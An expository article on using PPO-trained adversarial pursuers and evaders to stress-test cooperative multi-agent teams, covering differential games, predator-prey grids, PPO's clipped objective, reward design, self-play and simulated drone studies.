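# Adversarial pursuit policies trained with PPO as stress tests of multi-agent coordination

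## Pursuit games and the idea of a learned adversary

Pursuit–evasion is a family of problems in which one side tries to catch the other. Its modern theory grew out of military research in the 1950s, and since the 1980s AI researchers have used small versions of it to test whether several programs can work together. An adversarial pursuit policy is a rule for chasing or fleeing that a program has learned solely to make a particular team of cooperating agents do badly. A team can perform well against every opponent its designers try and still have a weakness that none of those opponents exposes. Training an opponent to find that weakness makes the pursuit game a stress test, which searches for conditions that make a system fail instead of sampling ordinary ones. A common training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the incentive for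 large changes in behaviour in each update.

### From differential games to predators on a grid

Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948 and began to develop a theory of dynamic games there in the early 1950s, working on two-player chases in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Breitner (2005), in *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions*, recounts that Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers and memoranda until his book on the subject appeared in 1965. One of those memoranda, *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954), deals with the definition of a differential game. In such a game, each player steers continuously, and differential equations determine how the positions change in response. The best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, sets a fast car with a wide turning circle against a slow pedestrian who can turn on the spot. The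 problem is to determine when the driver can be certain of a catch and when the pedestrian can dodge for ever.

It would be easy to plan the pursuit of a pedestrian who always runs the same way. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) points out that much work on pursuit makes some such assumption about the opponent. Differential games replace the assumption with a guarantee. Their solution is a saddle point, a pair of strategies that each secure a certain result for their own side whatever the other side does. Such solutions are hard to derive in realistic settings, but Weintraub and colleagues note that if the control rule of every player but one is fixed, the game becomes a simpler, one-sided control problem. A stress test of a team that no longer learns relies on the same reduction.

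In 1976 Torrence Parsons moved pursuit games onto a graph, a network of points connected by edges. In the "cops and robbers" version, the two sides take turns, and each player moves along an edge or stays put. A cop catches a robber by landing on the same point. The usual question is how many cops are needed to guarantee a catch, and on some graphs one is enough.

The version that became a test of cooperation is cruder. In the mid-1980s M. Benda and colleagues put four predators and one prey on a grid. The predators win by surrounding the prey so that it has no free square to move to. Asher, Barton and Zaroukian (2018), in *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios*, write that the original experiments were meant to show how different degrees of cooperation and control among the predators affect the efficiency of capture. Later researchers let the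 players move continuously, counted a touch as a capture, varied the numbers on each side and added obstacles. Stone and Veloso (2000), in their survey *Multiagent Systems*, use the task as their running example and call it a toy domain. They note that the original prey moved at random, and sometimes stood still to imitate a slower animal. They therefore class it as part of the environment, which means the predators had no opponent.

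### A running example

In an example game, four agents start near the centre of a square arena, 10 units by 10, with a few walls inside it and a site near each corner. The agents must visit all four sites between them within 100 time steps. A single pursuer, which is faster than the agents, chases them, and any agent it touches is out for the rest of the game. The team scores one point for each site that at least one agent reaches, so scores range from 0 to 4. The agents cannot send messages, and each sees only what is nearby and not behind a wall.

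The example is invented, and simple enough to follow by hand. It also supplies a concrete meaning for the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

### Agents, policies and the Markov game

Stone and Veloso define an agent as an entity with goals, actions and knowledge of its domain, situated in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, the part of the situation its sensors can detect. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps what it observes to an action, and the agent then receives a number called the reward. An episode is one complete game, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the return.

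A Markov game extends this to several agents in one environment. In the running example the state $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of the positions of all five players, the list of sites already visited, the list of agents already out, and the clock. Each team member $i$ picks an action $a_t^i$ and the adversary picks an action $b_t$ at the same moment. The next state depends on the current state and these actions, perhaps with an element of chance, and on nothing earlier:

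$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, a_t^2, a_t^3, a_t^4, b_t)$$

All four team members receive the same reward $r_t$, which is what makes the team cooperative. In the simplest case the adversary receives $-r_t$, so that every point the team loses is a point gained for the pursuer. Write $\pi$ for the four policies of the team and $\nu$ for the policy of the adversary. The team's expected return over an episode of $T$ steps is then

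$$V(\pi,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the return in the example is simply the number of sites visited.

A designer who wanted a guarantee of Isaacs's kind would look for the team with the best worst case, $\max_\pi \min_\nu V(\pi,\nu)$. A tester has a smaller problem. The team under test already exists, its policies are frozen (they no longer learn), and the tester wants the adversary that hurts it most:

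$$\nu^* = \arg\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu)$$

This $\nu^*$ is the best response to the team. Because $\pi$ stays fixed, the four agents are effectively part of the adversary's environment during training, so the tester can use methods built for a single learner.

Freezing the team also makes the result easier to interpret. When two opponents learn at once and one starts to win more often, it is unclear whether that one has improved or the other has got worse. Stone and Veloso describe this as a credit-assignment problem. They cite experiments by Sandholm and Crites on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side chooses to cooperate or defect. A learning agent played optimally against a fixed opponent, but when both sides learned, no stable solution emerged.

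### Why a team of competent agents can still fail

Suppose two members of the team in the arena pass close to the north-east site, with a wall hiding each from the other. Both turn towards the site, and the one that arrives second has no time left to reach the south-west site, which goes unvisited. This is a coordination failure because the agents' choices were incompatible, although either agent would have acted correctly alone.

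Partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the state, is one cause. For example, in an early predator study surveyed by Stone and Veloso, Stephens and Merx gave each predator a local rule to move to the nearest of the four squares next to the prey. The predators could not see one another, so two or more would head for the same square and block each other on the way, and the strategy was not very successful.

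Coordination is still difficult when the agents are no longer blind, because they act simultaneously and each must choose before it knows what the others have chosen. Predator A can base its move on a prediction of predator B's move, but B may be predicting A in the same way, and the chain of predictions has no natural end. Vidal and Durfee, who built predators that reason like this, had to limit the depth of the reasoning. Fuller information can even make coordination worse. In another study from the same survey, Sen and colleagues looked at identical agents that share a set of resources and do not communicate. The agents spread out when they had only partial views, but they all rushed to the least used resource at once when they could see the whole system.

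A team can avoid much of this by forming habits during training. For example, one agent might always take the northern sites, and another might always give way at a gap in the wall. These habits work without messages or long chains of prediction, and a team that has learned them may look very well coordinated. But because the habits are regular, an opponent with enough practice can learn to exploit them.

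### The adversary's two seats

The learned adversary can be either the pursuer or the evader. In the running example it chases a team that has a job to do, which tests whether the team can keep working while one member is in danger. Another agent has to take over the site of a teammate that is out of the game or has had to flee, and one may have to draw the pursuer away. A team that handles this badly tends to lose more than the caught agent's work. If one agent is caught and the other three all flee from the same corner, the sites of all four go unvisited.

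The roles can also be reversed, so that the adversary flees and the team must catch it. In the example, this means removing the sites and having the four agents hunt the fast player. The game then tests encirclement. A slower hunter cannot catch a faster evader alone in the open, so the hunters must approach from different sides and close the exits at about the same time. Weintraub and colleagues' overview includes a method by Huang and colleagues in which several pursuers cooperate closely to shrink the evader's Voronoi cell, the region of the arena closer to the evader than to any pursuer. Each pursuer moves to reduce the evader's room, which may not be the shortest path to the evader.

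In the classic grid task, the team plays the hunters, and it typically fails as Stephens and Merx found, when two hunters go after the same square. Good results on that task are weak evidence of how well a team will do when it has sites to visit, because hunters can all concentrate on one moving target, while the agents in the arena have to split up among four fixed sites and also watch the pursuer.

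### Random, scripted and learned opponents

Testers can choose from three kinds of opponent. A random opponent moves without regard to the team. A scripted opponent follows a rule that a person wrote, such as "run at the nearest agent". A learned opponent starts with no useful rule and learns one from the return it gets.

Early work on the grid task offers a warning about random opponents. Korf proposed a greedy rule in which each predator is attracted to the prey and repelled by the other predators, so that they approach from different sides. It worked so well that he concluded that explicit cooperation was rarely necessary, at least in this task. Haynes, Sen and colleagues, in *Evolving Multiagent Coordination Strategies with Genetic Programming*, then evolved the prey as well. Genetic programming breeds computer programs by selection and variation. It is not reinforcement learning, but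 it puts the same sort of pressure on the opponent to improve. To the researchers' surprise, a simple prey evolved that consistently evaded all of the predator strategies, both hand-written and evolved. According to Stone and Veloso's account, this prey just kept moving in a straight line.

A prey that moves at random stays in roughly the same neighbourhood, so greedy predators have time to close in on it. The world in these experiments wrapped round at the edges, so a prey that kept going straight never met a wall. Korf's rule had depended on the prey staying in roughly one area, which nobody had thought of as an assumption.

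Haynes and Sen let the predators evolve again to deal with the straight-line prey, but they still could not catch it reliably. Stone and Veloso observe that the predators could succeed if one stood still in the prey's path while the others surrounded it. They suspect that the evolution of the predators was not working well, or that the predators needed more ability, such as reasoning about past states. The prey therefore exposed a weakness of those predators and did not show that the task was impossible. This is the more useful finding for a stress test, because we learn little about coordination from a failure that no team could have avoided.

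In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) compared scripted pursuers with learned ones. They trained three pursuers and one evader together in an empty, bounded arena, using MADDPG, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than PPO. They then froze the evader's policy and tested it against five teams of three pursuers, with 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps for each team. One team consisted of the pursuers that had trained with the evader, and the other four were scripted. A scripted "chaser" heads at full speed for the evader's current position. An "interceptor" heads for the nearest point at which it can cut the evader off, given the evader's current speed and direction.

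| Pursuer team | Collisions with the evader, all episodes | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Three chasers | 144 | 0.14 |
| Two chasers, one interceptor | 907 | 0.91 |
| One chaser, two interceptors | 1,109 | 1.11 |
| Three interceptors | 1,377 | 1.38 |
| Three learned pursuers | 99,700 | 99.7 |

Anyone who tested this evader only against the scripts would have thought it nearly uncatchable. The learned pursuers touched it about 72 times as often as the best scripted team did. Some of that gap surely comes from the weakness of the scripts, which ignore teammates. A script with a rule for surrounding the evader might have done far better. The learned pursuers had also trained with this same evader for 100,000 episodes. Because the evader was alone, the experiment shows something about the value of learned opponents but not about coordination within a team under test.

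Sharma and colleagues also found that the evader behaved differently against the two types of pursuer. In an arena that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, the same frozen evader policy circled at an average radius of 0.5 to 0.55 against the scripted pursuers and 0.75 to 0.85 against the learned team. Testing a policy against one type of opponent therefore shows only part of its behavior.

The case for learned opponents can also be put as an inequality. For any scripted opponent $\nu_k$,

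$$\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu) \le V(\pi,\nu_k)$$

as long as the adversary's policy is flexible enough to imitate the script. A true best response therefore does at least as much damage as any script on the tester's list, though actual training only approximates it and may miss a weakness. The advantage is greatest against a team with regular habits. In the small zero-sum grid game that Littman studied, an opponent can completely counteract any deterministic policy, and for this reason his agents learned to choose their actions with some randomness.

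In the 10 by 10 arena, a random pursuer would occasionally run into an agent, but the team would usually collect most of its 4 points. A pursuer scripted to run at the nearest agent is more dangerous, but the team can learn to handle it by having one agent lead it around a wall while the other three visit the sites. A learned pursuer can learn to ignore the decoy if following it doesn't increase its reward. It might instead learn to hover between the two northern sites, close enough to both to make the agents heading there turn back. If those two agents then go to the same southern site, the team misses two points even though the pursuer hasn't touched anyone.

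## How the adversary is trained with PPO

The tester approximates the best response $\nu^*$ by running a learning algorithm against the frozen team, often for tens of millions of time steps. PPO requires no information about the team beyond its behaviour.

### The frozen team as part of the environment

At every step of the running example, the simulator runs the four frozen policies to get the team's actions, and the pursuer supplies the fifth action, $b_t$. Once we average over any randomness in the team's choices, the next state depends only on the current state and on $b_t$:

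$$P_\pi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,b_t)=\sum_{a^1,\dots,a^4}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^1,\dots,a^4,b_t)\,\prod_{i=1}^{4}\pi^i(a^i\mid o_t^i)$$

Here $o_t^i$ is what agent $i$ sees in state $s_t$, and $\pi^i(a^i\mid o_t^i)$ is the probability that it picks action $a^i$. $P$ describes the rules of the game, and $P_\pi$ combines those rules with the team's policies. This turns the five-player game into a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent setting of reinforcement learning.

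Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction in *Adversarial Policies* to attack simulated robots that play football and wrestle. They gave the attacker unlimited access to the frozen policy's actions but no access to its weights or activations. Knowing the rules of the game isn't enough to know $P_\pi$, because the team's policies are a black box, so the attacker has to learn from samples. They also argue that a frozen opponent is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

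If the pursuer sees only part of the arena, the problem is still a single-agent one but becomes partially observed. *Diffusion-Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Motion Planning in Multi-agent Adversarial Games* (2024) sets up such a problem for an evader that must reach a hideout while search parties, helicopters and cameras track it. The evader observes the searchers but not the positions of the cameras. The pursuer's problem is also partially observed if the team's agents run on recurrent networks, because the information these networks carry from one step to the next is part of the environment, and the pursuer can't see it even with a full view of the arena. The usual remedy is to give the pursuer memory, either as a recurrent network or as a short list of past observations.

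### One round of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO. Each round starts with a policy $\nu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the current weights of the pursuer's network. The algorithm runs this policy in many copies of the game at once and records the pursuer's observations $o_t$, actions $b_t$ and rewards $g_t$. In the simplest case, $g_t$ is the negative of the team's reward.

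The next job is to work out which actions were good. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that the pursuer can expect from a given point onwards. Write this estimate as $\hat V$. The surprise in a single step is

$$\delta_t=g_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic expects the team to visit two more sites, so $\hat V(s_t)=-2$. The pursuer moves into a gap in the wall, an agent turns back, and the estimate rises to $-1.5$. No site was visited in that step, so $g_t=0$, and with $\gamma=1$ the surprise is $0-1.5+2=0.5$. The move was worth half a site more than the critic expected. The advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

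$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's value estimate for the next state to account for later rewards, and at 1 it uses all the rewards in the recorded stretch of play. A value of 0.95 is common.

PPO then changes the weights to $\theta$ so that actions with positive advantage become more likely. It tracks the change with a probability ratio, which has the same letter as the team's reward by convention but is a different quantity:

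$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\nu_\theta(b_t\mid o_t)}{\nu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(b_t\mid o_t)}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that the new policy is 50% more likely than the old one to take the recorded action in that situation. If the algorithm simply maximised the average of $r_t\hat A_t$, it could raise the score by pushing ratios very far from 1, on the strength of data that came from a policy it has since left behind. PPO maximises a clipped version instead:

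$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

$\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is the average over the recorded steps, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With $\epsilon=0.2$ the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and there are four cases outside it:

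| Ratio $r$ | Advantage $A$ | $rA$ | Clipped ratio × $A$ | Minimum | Does this sample still push on the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Yes, to make the action less likely |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Yes, to make the action more likely |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No |

When the good action's ratio is 1.5, its term is cut from 3.0 to 2.4 and stays there however much further the ratio rises, so making the action even more likely no longer improves the objective. A bad action can easily reach the same ratio by accident, because all actions share the same network and a change that promotes one may promote another. The bad action keeps its full penalty of −3.0. If its term were clipped too, the penalty would be flat at −2.4 and would provide no gradient to undo the mistake. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement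 and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as a pessimistic bound, which ignores excessive improvements but still counts changes for the worse. The ratio can still leave the range, since clipping removes only the incentive to push it further out.

The algorithm passes over the same batch of data several times, then discards it, sets $\theta_{\text{old}}$ to $\theta$ and starts the next round. Most versions also train the critic in the same pass and add a small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random enough to keep exploring.

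Schulman and colleagues found that clipping made a large difference in their tests. They trained on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. These were single-robot tasks with no opponent, but an adversary training against a frozen team faces a problem of the same form.

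### What to reward the adversary for

The reward determines which weakness the adversary looks for. The simplest reward is a bonus for each capture. In the arena, a pursuer trained on that bonus would learn to chase whichever agent is easiest to catch. If that agent has already visited its site and has nothing left to do, capturing it doesn't lower the team's score. The pursuer might make several captures in games where the team still scores all 4 points.

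Rewarding the pursuer with the negative of the team's return is closer to what the tester wants to know, and it gives the pursuer a reason to guard a gap or hover between sites without touching anyone. Discounting complicates this slightly because it also rewards delay. With the common value $\gamma=0.99$, a site visited at step 20 lowers the pursuer's return by 0.82, and the same site visited at step 80 lowers it by only 0.45. Delaying the visit from step 20 to step 80 therefore gains the pursuer nearly half as much as preventing it, and the pursuer may learn to hold agents up when the tester cares only about whether they arrive. Gleave and colleagues avoided intermediate goals. They gave their adversary a positive reward at the end of a game it won and a negative one if it lost or tied.

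Rewards like these are rare, so many designers add distance shaping, a small reward at every step for getting closer to the target. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, gave a pursuing drone $0.05\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$ at each step, where $d_t$ is its distance in metres from the evader. Without discounting, these terms add up to 0.05 times the difference between the first distance and the last. Their arena measures 10 by 10 by 4 metres, so this total cannot exceed about 0.74. The capture bonus is 10, so the shaping guides the pursuer without outweighing the reward for capture.

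Other forms of shaping have a larger effect on the total reward. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) penalises the pursuer by 0.001 per metre of distance at every step. A pursuer that stays 10 metres away for a full game of 1,000 steps loses 10, as much as it would gain from a catch. In the 10 by 10 arena, this penalty would encourage the pursuer to follow the nearest agent when it should be guarding a site. Straight-line distance is also misleading wherever a wall is in the way.

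*Adaptive Interception in Dynamic Domains* (Akinmolayan, Josyula and Casbeer, 2026) used an uneven distance reward for a single pursuer, which earned 1 for each unit of distance closed and lost only 0.5 for each unit opened. In theory, a pursuer could gain reward by moving back and forth, although small time penalties would reduce the gain. The trained pursuer evidently didn't get stuck doing this, since it caught the evader in 94% of games, with a median time of about 1.8 seconds.

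The same study shows how testers can build their expectations into the result through the reward. In its multi-agent version, three evaders attack two guarded stations, and Akinmolayan and colleagues report that one evader learns to sacrifice itself as a decoy. But their reward table includes a bonus of 8 for a decoy's sacrifice, so this behaviour is weak evidence that decoys are the best way to beat that defence.

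Reward rules that make sense for training agile drones can remove the behaviour a stress test is meant to find. Gavin and colleagues noticed that the evader quickly learned to fly close to the walls because the pursuer had learned to avoid them. They added a buffer zone along each wall, penalised only the evader for entering it, and gave neither side a reward when the other crashed. In a stress test, however, the pursuer's avoidance of walls is a weakness the tester would want to find. In a game with several pursuers, the tester would also want to reward an evader for luring two of them into a collision, because that is a clear coordination failure.

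### Several pursuers at once

If the tester uses two pursuers, they must also coordinate with each other. Independent PPO (IPPO) trains each pursuer with its own advantage estimate, based on that pursuer's observations. Each pursuer treats its partner as part of the environment, so the environment changes as the partner learns. MAPPO trains all the pursuers with a shared critic that can take the full state as input. The critic is needed only during training, and afterwards each pursuer acts on its own observations.

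With either method, the pursuers can share parameters, so that they all run the same policy network. They still behave differently because each feeds the network its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that IPPO and MAPPO typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, although MAPPO could do better with a critic whose inputs were hand-picked for the task.

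When several adversaries train together, sharing network parameters may help them considerably. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), the paper that introduced MAPPO, compares shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft battle maps, with six seeds per map. On an easy map, the median win rate was 100% with sharing and 99.1% without. On one hard map it was 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without, and on another it was 88.3% with sharing and 11.4% without. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, which probably explains much of the gap. These teams were learning to win battles, so the results apply to groups of adversaries only by analogy.

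Pursuers with different roles need something to distinguish them. Akinmolayan and colleagues did this for evaders by adding a role label to each one's observations, so that one network could control both a leader and its supporters. The tester must also decide how much information the pursuers can share. If they pool all their observations, they are in effect a single player and may find weaknesses that separate pursuers with limited views could never exploit.

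### PPO or an off-policy method

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from games played by the current policy and then discards them. Off-policy algorithms keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. MADDPG, which Sharma and colleagues used for their learned pursuers, is off-policy and gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is also off-policy, and it rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied during training.

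Replay works well against a frozen team, because a game recorded at the start of training still accurately shows how the team reacts. Off-policy methods are therefore attractive when each game takes a lot of time or compute, for instance because the team runs on large networks or real robots. If the team is also learning, the replay buffer fills with games against outdated versions of it, and PPO has an advantage because it discards its data after each update.

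The waste hardly matters with a fast simulator. Gavin and Bronz processed about 350,000 steps per second on one desktop machine in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At that speed, the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used to train each adversary would take about a minute.

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER, an actor-critic method that uses replay, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the better average score over all of training, a measure that favors fast learning, in 30 games and ACER in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, however, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. Atari games are very different from pursuing a team, but the result is a reason not to assume that PPO will find the most damaging adversary. A tester with enough computing time can run both PPO and an off-policy method and keep whichever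 adversary does more damage.

### When the other side learns too

Many pursuit studies train both the team and the adversary through self-play, in which each side improves by playing the other. A common method is to freeze one side while the other trains and then swap them, so that each stage is a single-agent or purely cooperative problem. Akinmolayan and colleagues change which side trains every 100,000 steps.

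If each side always trains against the latest version of the other, it tends to lose the ability to beat earlier versions. Fictitious self-play keeps a pool of past opponents and trains against a mixture of them. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks the difficult ones more often. In Gavin and Bronz's version, a pursuer team scores 0 against an evader if the evader survives or a pursuer crashes, and 1 if the evader crashes. If the team catches the evader, an earlier catch scores higher. An opponent against which the team scores $x$ gets the weight $(1-x)^2$. An evader against which the team scores 0.2 has weight 0.64, and one against which it scores 0.9 has weight 0.01, so this sampling picks the harder evader 64 times as often. Half of all training games use this sampling, and the other half are against the latest evader.

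Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, choose the mixture by solving a game. The algorithm plays every policy in one side's pool against every policy in the other's and records the results in a table. It uses the table to work out how each side should mix its existing policies, then trains a best response to the opponent's mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats.

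All these methods change the question that the adversary answers. An adversary trained against a pool of teams $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ with weights $w_k$ looks for

$$\nu_{\text{pool}}=\arg\min_\nu\sum_k w_k V(\pi_k,\nu)$$

This pool adversary must do well on average, so training removes tactics that work against one team but fail against the others. That makes it a better opponent to train against, and a more useful one for testing when the tester doesn't know which team the adversary will face. When used to test one particular team, however, it may miss a weakness that only that team has.

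Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, measured how specialised trained responses can be. Two drones hunt an evader among buildings that block their view. One flies high and tracks the evader, while the other flies low and can intercept it. The researchers trained each new policy against a fixed opponent, starting with a pair of pursuers against a first evader, then a second evader against that pair, and then a second pair against the second evader.

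| | First evader | Second evader |
|---|---|---|
| First pursuer pair wins | 80% | 3% |
| Second pursuer pair wins | 10% | 60% |

The fall from 80% to 3% is the result of a small stress test in which the pursuers are the team under test and the second evader is the learned adversary. The second pair of pursuers recovers most of the loss but wins only 10% of games against the evader that the first pair caught easily.

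*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain of nine pursuer teams and eight evaders, each trained with PPO for 20 million steps on a 25 by 25 grid. The pursuers trained against a given evader again did best against it, with win rates 32% higher on average than those of the alternatives. When another controller played the first part of the game, these pursuers did worse the later they took over, even though they were facing the evader they had trained against. A best response is specialised to the situations that arise in its training games as well as to its opponent. A tester who always starts the pursuer in the same corner may therefore get an adversary that is harmless when it starts elsewhere.

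### Drones that learn to intercept

The most detailed recent tests of these training schemes use simulated drones. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz trained one pursuer and one evader with PPO, each against the latest version of the other. The pursuer carries a net and is as agile as the evader. The pursuer's return rose, collapsed when the evader learned to dodge, and recovered when the pursuer found a new approach. This cycle repeated several times before the curves levelled off.

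In an arena of 40 by 40 by 14 metres, the trained pursuer caught the trained evader in 66.5% of 10,000 games. It caught a hovering drone in only 20.7% of games, and most of the failures ended when time ran out. A scripted pursuer that flew straight at the target caught the hovering drone every time. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the trained pursuer had rarely encountered a stationary target in training and had learned to act as if the target would suddenly escape.

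They also read the flat curves as a sign that the two policies were approaching an equilibrium, but the hovering result makes that hard to believe. In a zero-sum game, a pursuer at equilibrium does at least as well against any other evader as against the equilibrium evader, and this pursuer did far worse against a hovering one. The rewards aren't exactly zero-sum, so the argument isn't conclusive, but small penalties for crashing or steering are unlikely to explain a drop from 66.5% to 20.7%.

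Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested whether a pool of old opponents prevents this kind of forgetting. They also used PPO with one pursuer and one evader, trained in alternating stages. In one run the learner trained against an older opponent with probability 0.75, and in the other it always faced the newest. After six stages, the pursuers caught three simple evaders at these rates:

| Training opponents | Hovering | Flying in a circle | Moving away from the pursuer |
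|---|---|---|---|
| Older ones with probability 0.75 | 97.7% | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| Newest only | 64.5% | 80.9% | 47.3% |

The benefit is clear, but Sánchez Roncero and colleagues overstate the improvement by calling it "monotonic". Even with the pool, the catch rate against the evader that moves away fell from 89.1% at the third stage to 68.0% at the fourth, then rose to 85.2% before settling at 80.9%.

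Gavin and Bronz extended the problem to three pursuers and one evader. The pursuers trained with MAPPO, sharing one policy network and using a critic that also received the opponent's actions as input. Each side trained for 5 billion steps, which took about five and a half hours in all. Gavin and Bronz also tested three versions with parts of the method removed. One trained only against a scripted evader, and another only against the latest learned evader. The third kept the prioritised sampling but steered by choosing a velocity instead of setting thrust and rotation rates directly, as the full method does. The table gives the share of 10,000 games in which each team caught the evader.

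| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest pursuers only | Evader trained with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Trained on latest evader only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritised sampling, velocity control | 59.0% | 63.8% | 17.7% |
| Full method | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Part of the full method's lead in the last column must come from familiarity, because its pursuers had trained alongside that evader's predecessors. Familiarity can't explain its lead in the middle column, where the evader had trained with the second row's pursuers but the full method's pursuers caught it nearly twice as often.

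In the first column, pursuers trained only on the scripted evader caught it in 65.2% of games, while pursuers trained on a varied pool of learned evaders caught it in 88.1%. This is odd because a true best response to the scripted evader would do at least as well against it as any other policy, at least on the reward used in training. The first group had therefore probably settled on a mediocre strategy that the scripted evader never forced them to improve. For a stress test, training directly against the frozen team may likewise not produce the most damaging adversary. One option is to train a generalist by self-play first and then continue its training against the frozen team.

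Akinmolayan and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their pursuers combine a PPO policy with a classical formula for the interception point. Four of them defended the stations in 78.5% of games against three learned evaders, compared with 52.3% for purely classical pursuers. The paper mentions 100 evaluation games, but neither percentage is possible with exactly 100 games, so there must have been more games or some averaging. In the single-pursuer test, the learned pursuer scored 94% and the classical one 24%, but the learned pursuer flew at 10 metres per second and the classical one at 4, so speed alone could account for much of the gap.

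### Where the training goes wrong

PPO learns nothing about captures until some happen. If an untrained pursuer never affects the score, the critic soon predicts the outcome and every advantage is close to zero. The usual solution is to start with an easier problem. Akinmolayan and colleagues set the evader's speed to 0.7 times the pursuer's, then to 0.9 and finally to 1.1. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues began with scripted opponents. A tester can't slow down a frozen team without changing what is being tested, but can start the pursuer close to the agents, or give it extra speed at first and remove it later. Shaping is not always necessary. In their 2026 study, Kalanther and colleagues rewarded the pursuers only for a capture, and their chain began with an evader that mixed planned routes with random moves.

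Even with plenty of captures, the adversary can get stuck on a strategy that is decent but far from the best. Gavin and Bronz's three pursuers seldom surrounded the evader. They mostly attacked in quick succession, one drone at a time, while the others waited for a second chance. The researchers suspect that the pursuers formed this habit early, when the evader was still clumsy and direct attacks worked, and were slow to replace it with encirclement. The researchers also note that the evader had so little room that the pursuers may not have needed to surround it. In the running example, a pursuer that has learned to chase the nearest agent may never discover that hovering between two sites does more damage, because its first clumsy attempts at hovering would score worse than the chase. A larger entropy bonus or restarting from different random weights may help.

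Results also depend on the random seed and on tuning. On one StarCraft map in the MAPPO paper, the median win rate with shared networks was 84.4%, but the standard deviation across six seeds was 34 percentage points, so at least one run must have gone badly. Gleave and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and with a random search over 100 combinations, then trained five seeds for each adversary and kept the best. This is the right choice when looking for the team's worst case, but the tester should run the chosen adversary again on new games because some of its lead may be luck. If all five seeds fail, the cause may be poor training rather than a strong team.

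## Designing the arena: speed, sensing and obstacles

The arena's design can determine the outcome of a stress test before any training starts. A pursuer slower than every agent won't catch any of them on an open plane, however long PPO trains it, and a pursuer five times as fast as the agents will catch them all, however well they cooperate. Neither setup tests coordination. Useful settings fall between these extremes, where agents that work together do clearly better than agents that don't. An easy way to find them is to replace the team with a single agent, or with several agents that ignore one another. If the score barely changes, the arena isn't testing cooperation.

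Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with simulated drones in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*. Their circular arena has a radius of 9 metres and up to nine small obstacles. Two pursuers, each with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, have 30 seconds to get one of them within 1.4 metres of an evader. The researchers trained the pair with MAPPO and also trained a lone pursuer for the same task.

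### Speed and turning

In the empty arena, a lone pursuer caught an evader of equal speed in every game. It caught none when the evader moved at 1.0 metres per second, while the trained pair caught every evader, even at 1.6 metres per second. Cooperation therefore becomes necessary somewhere between equal speed and an evader that is 25% faster. A pair following a simple hand-written rule of attraction to the evader also succeeded in every game at equal speed, but in only 17% at 1.0 metres per second, so a test at equal speed would not have distinguished it from the trained pair.

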